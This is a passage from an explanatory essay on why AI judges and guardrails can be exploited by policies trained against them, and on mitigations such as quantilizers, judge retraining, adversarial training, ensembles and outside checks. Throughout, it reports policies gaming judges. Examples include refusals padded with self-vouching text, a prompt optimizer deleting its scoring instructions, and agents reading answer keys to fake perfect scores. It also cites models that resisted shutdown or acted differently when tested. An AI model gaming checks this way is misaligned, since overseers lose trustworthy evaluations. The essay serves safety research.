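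The calculation for the chatbot holds 10,000 harmful messages fixed and counts the possible Predictors that would pass them all. Training a policy against a frozen guardrail instead keeps the Predictor fixed and changes the messages.

Suppose this Predictor passes 1% of harmful messages, with its mistakes scattered at random across wordings. If the chatbot rewrites each message until one version passes, it needs 100 drafts on average. Getting all 10,000 messages past the guardrail takes about a million drafts, or roughly 244 rounds of sampling at 4,096 answers per round. The Predictor's errors are uncoordinated, but the chatbot coordinates them by selecting the drafts that pass.

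A much better Predictor helps less than one might expect. If it passes 0.01% of harmful messages instead of 1%, the chance that a fixed set of 10,000 would all pass falls from 10^−20,000 to 10^−40,000. But the number of drafts the chatbot needs to get 10,000 harmful messages past it rises only from one million to 100 million.

The same effect could arise without the policy planning it, if training rewarded messages for passing the guardrail while keeping users engaged, and engaging messages were sometimes harmful. The theorem remains true, but its definition of danger depends on what would happen if the software released the guarded outputs. If the deployment includes a policy that searches for errors, almost any imperfect Predictor could count as dangerous. R would then be close to 1, and the bound would provide no guarantee.

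The guarantee of accuracy has a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues argue that with more training, the Predictor will almost never be confident where the ideal posterior is not, on the questions expected in use. They note that a given Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. A policy trained against the Predictor can make those questions common.

Their design offers some protection. The Predictor would treat a policy's statement that its answer is excellent as a claim by the policy, not as a fact. This might have defeated the policy that surrounded its refusals with text vouching for them, and the one that wrote fake assessments of its own answers. The Predictor should also be uncertain about an unfamiliar message, which would make the guardrail more likely to block it. An exploit would therefore need to be harmful but look clearly safe. For reasons like these, Bengio and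 colleagues expect the design to be partly robust to adversarial queries, but they leave the question to future work.

### An exact guardrail and a learned one

A goalless guardrail could in principle withstand this kind of search. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that considers many theories of how the world works and relies on the more pessimistic of the plausible ones.

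Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% given the data, and the chance that an action causes harm is 1%, 5% and 90% under them respectively. The weighted average is 11%. A guardrail that blocks actions above 20% would allow this one if it used the average, but would block it if it used the most pessimistic theory.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, it keeps the third theory if α is 0.1 or less. Let p be the probability the guardrail assigned to the true theory before seeing any data. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories the guardrail keeps.

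This guarantee covers every possible action at once, including one that an agent chose because the guardrail rates it as safe. No action is more dangerous than the guardrail estimates, so the agent gains nothing by searching for one that is.

The drawback is that the guardrail has to be cautious. If p is 1% and the developer wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0005, so the guardrail has to account for very unlikely theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which an agent chose among ten options and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent.

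The guarantee also requires the true theory to be among those considered and the records of harm to be reliable. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the records. A sufficiently cautious guardrail would keep both theories until then, and could block the first tampering attempt if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

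A real guardrail would use a neural network to approximate these calculations, and the guarantee doesn't cover the network's errors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The exact guardrail withstands a search for loopholes because its risk estimates are high enough for every action. A network that also has no goals can still give estimates that are too low for some actions.

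### Helpers that another system can exploit

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, made a more general argument about this weakness in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment proposals use one or more helper models to train or check a main system. The helper fails if the main system has both the ability and the incentive to exploit it. FAR.AI gave subjective ratings to several proposals, including these:

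| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Model for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings don't depend on whether the helper has goals. The incentive comes from how developers use the helper, and it is highest when the helper's output is the training signal. The main system doesn't need a goal either. FAR.AI notes that the adversary may be a "relatively stupid" optimization process. Even an auditing tool comes under some pressure if developers retrain the model after every failed audit.

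FAR.AI also assumed that an adversary with moderate resources can exploit every machine learning system doing non-trivial work. It put the chance of solving this before AI transforms the world at 20%, and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%. These percentages are guesses, but the Go programs provided striking evidence for the assumption.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of it. The adversary lost to human amateurs but won 97% of its games against one superhuman version of KataGo. FAR.AI says training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

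The main attack let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not recognize the danger to the ring until it was too late. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand.

The comparison is imperfect because KataGo is a player, not a judge. The adversary could also query KataGo's network while planning its moves, which gave it more information than a policy gets from a judge's scores. But Go should have favoured the defender in other ways. The rules allow few moves, KataGo trained specifically to beat an opponent, and its average play was already superhuman.

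*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training, and the new version easily beat the original adversary. But newly trained adversaries won 91% of games with a different trick at a moderate search setting, and 56% with a new form of the ring attack against a later version using much more search.

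Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training the adversary and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of games against it at the moderate setting, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another didn't remove the weakness either, and the resulting program lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary.

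Defending against one fixed attack was easy, and all three defences made new attacks harder to some degree, but patching the known attacks did not remove the underlying mistake. A developer who patches a judge after each exploit may also leave the underlying mistake in place.

Recent matches suggest that average strength and resistance to attack are still separate in Go. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026), so KataGo was still the stronger player in ordinary play. A month later, the champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could beat the best programs by playing messy, foolish-looking moves (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). Ke's remark is weaker evidence than a measured win rate,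 but it agrees with the experiments.

The evidence on language models is mixed. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that progress on robustness has been slow even for toy problems, and that the problems language models pose are harder and less clearly defined. But *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, an article in AI Frontiers, reports that companies have made the models they host much harder to manipulate, although determined experts still succeed. A company can also suspend an account that keeps attacking its model, whereas a developer training a policy deliberately sends the judge thousands of answers and reinforces those that score well.

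### Whether a judge that cared would do better

Goals might also protect a judge. If 500 students in a row praise their own reasoning in nearly identical words, a human examiner who cares about grading correctly will become suspicious, look for outside evidence and perhaps warn the school. A frozen judge that scores each essay separately may give all 500 full marks.

Much of what helps the examiner is ability and procedure, and a system without goals can have both. Software around a judge can compare answers across a batch, look up sources and alert a person to repeated phrases. The judge itself can estimate the probability that somebody wrote a passage to mislead it. Bengio and colleagues point out that their Predictor could represent a scheming agent without being one, and that recognizing such an agent would raise the Predictor's estimate of harm.

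An examiner with goals has an advantage when a trick is unlike anything the developers planned for, because the examiner can decide to investigate in a new way. FAR.AI points out that a judge that keeps learning during training can also correct its errors, if people notice the exploit and respond in time. But this benefit comes from updating the judge and doesn't require it to have goals.

A system with good intentions can also be fooled. KataGo's training and search aim at winning, which is roughly a Go program's equivalent of good intentions, but it still misjudged the ring of stones. FAR.AI likewise warns that an AI that cares about our interests could harm us if someone tricked it.

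A judge that wants to be right could still use its verdicts to shape the policy, unless it only wants to be right about the answer it is grading. If it wanted all its future verdicts to be accurate, it could reward simple, predictable answers, because a policy that gave only such answers would be easier to grade. Bengio and colleagues discuss the same danger in a system that learns to influence the world so that its predictions come true. A judge that works hard on the current answer without considering what its verdict will cause is still goalless in the relevant sense.

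### Whether today's judges are goalless

The Predictor is a proposal, and today's judges are trained differently. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect hidden goals in ordinary language models. Pretraining teaches models to imitate people, including their drives, and reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers for their effect on raters. To preserve their safety guarantees, they would therefore not start the Predictor from a pretrained language model.

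They also cite recent studies in which models deceived people, resisted shutdown, or behaved differently when they detected a test. Those studies examined models performing tasks or holding conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about grading. The o3 experiments described earlier are somewhat more direct, but they tested the model being graded rather than the judge.

Reward models are more likely than chat models to lack goals, although most start from pretrained language models and may keep some of what those models learned. Developers who use a chat model as a judge can't assume the first three worries are gone. Even the test of changing only the stated consequences of a verdict could miss a goal, because a judge that recognized the test could give the same verdict each time.

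## Ways to end the regress without a perfect judge

If every judge needed a better judge to check it, the checking would never end. Developers can avoid this by checking a judge against something other than another judge, as a shop tests its scales with a known weight, or by limiting the harm that an unchecked error can do. Some of these methods align the judge, meaning they bring its verdicts closer to the intended standard, while others leave its errors in place and reduce their effect on the policy.

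### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which uses a faulty score without maximizing it (summarized in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, which is the top 1% if q = 0.01. With a judge, the base distribution can be the starting policy, and the judge's scores can rank its answers.

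Every answer in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest disappear. So no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Multiplying each answer's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives Taylor's bound:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The guarantee holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including one the developer has not thought of. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

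Suppose the judge ranks the earlier exploit, which starts out in one of every 10,000 outputs, above everything else. The last column below shows the quantilizer's average score, in standard deviations above the average answer, if there were no exploit and scores followed a bell curve.

| q | Exploit's share under the quantilizer | Exploit's share under best-of-n, with n = 1/q | Average score without the exploit |
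|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 63% | 4.0 |

At q = 0.01, the exploit makes up at most 1% of outputs, however far it outscores honest answers. Under a KL penalty, a four-point lead was enough to raise the same exploit to 99.9% of outputs. At q = 0.0001, the exploit fills the entire top fraction and the bound gives no protection.

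Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q, because it can select the exploit only if the exploit is among the n samples. The bound also follows from an exact formula given by Beirami and colleagues. Let a be the chance that a random answer scores no higher than a given answer, and b the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n outputs the given answer with probability aⁿ − bⁿ. This is at most n(a − b), which is n times the answer's starting probability.

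With such a cap, a developer can learn about selected outputs by testing ordinary ones. If a developer checks 30,000 outputs from the starting policy and finds no exploit, exploits probably make up less than one in 10,000 of that policy's outputs. At q = 0.01, they will then make up less than 1% of the quantilizer's outputs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies a similar cap to policies in general. It limits how much more likely any output can be than under a safe reference policy, so that data from the safe policy are enough to estimate the new policy's losses.

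This ends the regress, although the developer still needs a reliable way to recognize bad answers among ordinary outputs. The judge is no better, but the policy depends on it less. The cap has to apply to behaviour, because a limit on the length of an edit guarantees little. Wahi points out that adding a single line to a prompt can substantially change a model's outputs.

### What limited pressure costs

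On some tasks the developer gives up little. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes the standard result that, when quality follows a bell curve, even a perfect choice among N answers gains on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, which is 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000. The possible harm grows much faster with N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-N falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows at least as fast as the square root of N times the judge's error.

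A quantilizer loses much more performance on hard tasks, because the cap that limits rare exploits limits rare correct answers just as much. If one answer in a million is correct, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces a correct answer at most once in 10,000 attempts.

*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) calculates the trade-off for a gentler version of best-of-n, assuming that the judge's errors follow a bell curve. As the number of samples grows, the answer chosen by ordinary best-of-n almost always outscores a random answer, but the errors inflate its score without limit. With the gentler method, the inflation levels off. At one setting, it levels off at one standard deviation of the judge's errors, and the chosen answer outscores a random one only 76% of the time.

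In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one task, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured only how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the score-maximizing agents on all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

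Carey also restates Taylor's guarantee in a form that helps in choosing q. If the score leaves out an average loss of k per demonstration, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. If k is 0.01 and scores follow the bell curve in the table, this guaranteed minimum is about 1.7 at both q = 0.1 and q = 0.01, but −6.6 at q = 0.001.

The guarantee assumes that the missing part of the score has an upper limit. If that part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might keep the harms in the demonstrations and lose the benefits that made up for them. For example, demonstrations by surgeons include many cuts that would be terrible without the rest of the operation.

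MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices, because the factors multiply. If a developer selects the top 1% of outputs, trains a new policy to imitate them, and then repeats the process, an exploit that began in 0.01% of outputs could appear in 1% after the first round and 100% after the second. The cap protects a training process only if it covers all the rounds together.

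The base distribution may also be untrustworthy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a KL penalty that keeps an agent close to a learned prediction of what a trusted person would do. They proved that the penalty may not reliably control an advanced agent. They say today's systems are too weak to show this exact failure, though fine-tuning a language model gave some evidence that it matters in practice. A quantilizer that used the same kind of prediction as its base distribution could have a similar weakness, since its bound is relative to the prediction, not the person.

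### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

Another approach is to update the judge as the policy trains. After some training, the developer collects new preference labels on the policy's latest outputs, retrains the judge on them and resumes training the policy. If the policy has started to exploit an error in the judge, the new data will contain examples of the exploit.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and judges of 70 or 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions. The gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed each round. Policies trained against the first judge had negative gold scores once they moved more than about 200 nats, whereas those trained against the fourth judge kept positive scores even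 at large distances. The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The best results came from training each new judge on the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original weights each time. When policies instead continued from the previous round's weights, many never recovered from overoptimizing against the early judges, even though later judges were better.

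Judges can go out of date even when nobody trains a policy against them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on older models' answers to competition mathematics problems. The judges' accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the answers of newer, stronger models. Retraining the judges on newer answers raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

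In both studies, the new labels came from a source that was correct by definition. Singh and colleagues used answer keys, and Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and measure the results. A developer without such a source has to rely on people or another model. If the policy's exploit fools them too, as the refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled the gold judge, the new labels will train the judge to approve of the exploit.

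Retraining aligns the judge only as far as the labeller is reliable on the policy's latest outputs, so the regress continues with the labeller. But the labeller has a smaller task than the judge, and can spend far longer on each of a thousand comparisons per round than the judge can on each of the millions of answers it has to score.

### Training the judge against an adversary

A developer can also look for exploits before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary trained to write answers that one judge scored above average and a second judge scored very low. The researchers attacked three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human reviewers agreed that the adversary's answer was worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The first model gave high scores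 to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues then retrained 8-billion-parameter judges on about 1,000 extra comparisons, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find exploits. Policies trained against the new judges kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps as usual. This took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. The judges' accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so that test would hardly have shown the improvement.

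The procedure needs no new human labels because it uses a second judge instead. The second judge can be imperfect, but its errors have to differ from the first judge's. Disagreement between two judges was almost unrelated to true quality on ordinary answers, with a correlation of −0.05, but on adversarial answers the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement was a useful sign of a bad answer.

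The adversary gets no reward for an exploit that fools both judges, so the method can miss such flaws, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Their adversary failed after two rounds, but a different one might still succeed. New adversaries kept beating KataGo, for example, after its developers had trained it against the known attacks. Adversarial training therefore aligns the judge only on the errors it finds, which slows exploitation but doesn't rule it out.

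### Several judges

If two judges can expose each other's errors, a developer might have several judges score every answer. Suppose three judges each give an honest answer a score of 6, while two of them give an exploit 10 and the third gives it 2. The exploit wins if the developer averages the scores, because its average is 7.3, but it loses if the developer uses the lowest score. An exploit that all three judges score above 6 wins under either rule.

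Early work on ensembles, which are small groups of reward models, includes *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Bukharin and colleagues summarize the early results as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles did better than single judges, and did best when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in their fine-tuning. Even then, some exploits survived because all the members made similar errors.

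Saving computing power may make this problem worse. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that use less of it, including one in which all the members share a single network and differ only in their final scoring layer. It cites a comparison in which members with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in that layer. This fits the finding about pretraining, since judges with more in common probably share more errors.

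Results from 2026 show the same limit for prompted language models. Majority votes among different judge models did not prevent wrong answers in Iyengar's mathematics test or the loss of former-state capitals in Yue and Vance's test, so using several model families doesn't guarantee independent errors.

An ensemble of judges is in effect a new judge that makes fewer errors than its members, so it is better aligned than they are, and the policy's training depends less on any one of them. But the policy can still exploit the errors the judges share. Comparing the judges with one another will never reveal these errors, so finding them requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

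### Checks outside the judge

Answer keys, software tests and human reviewers can provide that evidence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of using them in systems that rewrote their own prompts to get higher scores. One system was meant to rate code as human experts would. A rewrite deleted its scoring instructions, and its replies no longer contained ratings. The surrounding software filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5, which happened to be close to the human average. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the broken prompt.

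Wahi's main remedy is a strict order of authority. Fixed rules check every proposed change, and a model's approval can't overrule a rejection. The model's verdict still matters for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as whether a new instruction will generalize or merely fits a test case. The system also hides some cases from the part that proposes changes. It includes a few cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. Wahi had seen agents whose true ability was 68% score 100% by reading stored answer keys.

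It also helps to measure different qualities separately. In another case that Wahi reports, a new prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by copying vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. A separate measure of how accurately the system identified defects did not change, which showed that the higher acceptance rate did not reflect a real improvement.

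Outside checks have errors too. A data-loading fault reversed some of the human labels in Wahi's tests, and the optimizer deleted correct legal rules to match one of the reversed labels. In the test of code ratings, engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories. A model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39, so part of the outside check was another judge model. The tests were also small, with 9 to 100 cases each, and one person reported them.

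Human review is most efficient after training, when an exploit that was once too rare to find has become common. If reviewers object to none of 300 randomly chosen outputs, the developer can be 95% confident that they would object to fewer than 1% of all outputs.

The developer must not then optimize against the reviewers. If the developer trains 50 versions of a policy and releases the one the reviewers like best, that may be the version whose faults are hardest for them to find.

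Developers have fewer outside checks for contested questions of value. If a policy advises doctors, a reference book can confirm a drug dose, but it can't settle whether to keep a grim prognosis from a frightened patient. Reviewers may disagree even when they understand all the facts. The developer can end the regress by choosing one answer as the standard and testing the judge against it, but people who reject the standard have no reason to accept the result.

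Parts of many such questions can be checked. A reviewer can establish whether the advice stated the prognosis correctly, omitted a treatment or broke the law, which leaves a smaller question for the judge. These checks reduce reliance on the judge, and they also help align it if the developer uses the results to correct its verdicts. The judge's verdict has the most influence on the part that remains in dispute, where there is also the least to check it against.

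### Using the last model to judge the next

The last proposal is bootstrapping, in which developers carefully check one model and then use it to judge its successor. The successor judges the model after that, and so on. People need to do the most demanding check only once, while models are still weak enough to understand.

The critic who objected that each model would be at most as well aligned as its predecessor may have been too optimistic, because a rare error in one judge could become common in the next. Suppose the first model, as judge, overrates a kind of bad advice that appears once in 10,000 answers. Training the second model against that judge can make it give the bad advice often. When the second model becomes the judge, it may fail to penalize advice that it would also give. Lu and colleagues found that models better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers,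 which makes this more plausible.

The judge's ability also matters. The older judges that Singh and colleagues tested were already somewhat less accurate on newer models' answers. Bootstrapping can work with a weaker judge where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. It is harder to see how a weaker model could check a plan whose consequences it can't foresee.

One proposal is to train a single model as both judge and policy, so that the judge has access to whatever the policy learns. But a model may use its knowledge to produce an answer and then fail to use it when judging that answer. Zhou's self-judging model ended up accepting nearly all of its own answers, although most were wrong.

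Caps on optimization pressure don't remove the difficulty either, because they multiply across generations as they do across rounds of training. If each generation can make an output up to 100 times as common, two generations can make it up to 10,000 times as common.

Bootstrapping by itself extends the trust people placed in the first model to models they have not checked. It does not align a judge or reduce reliance on one. It becomes more defensible if people repeat some of the outside checks in each generation, because a flaw then persists only if those checks miss it every time.
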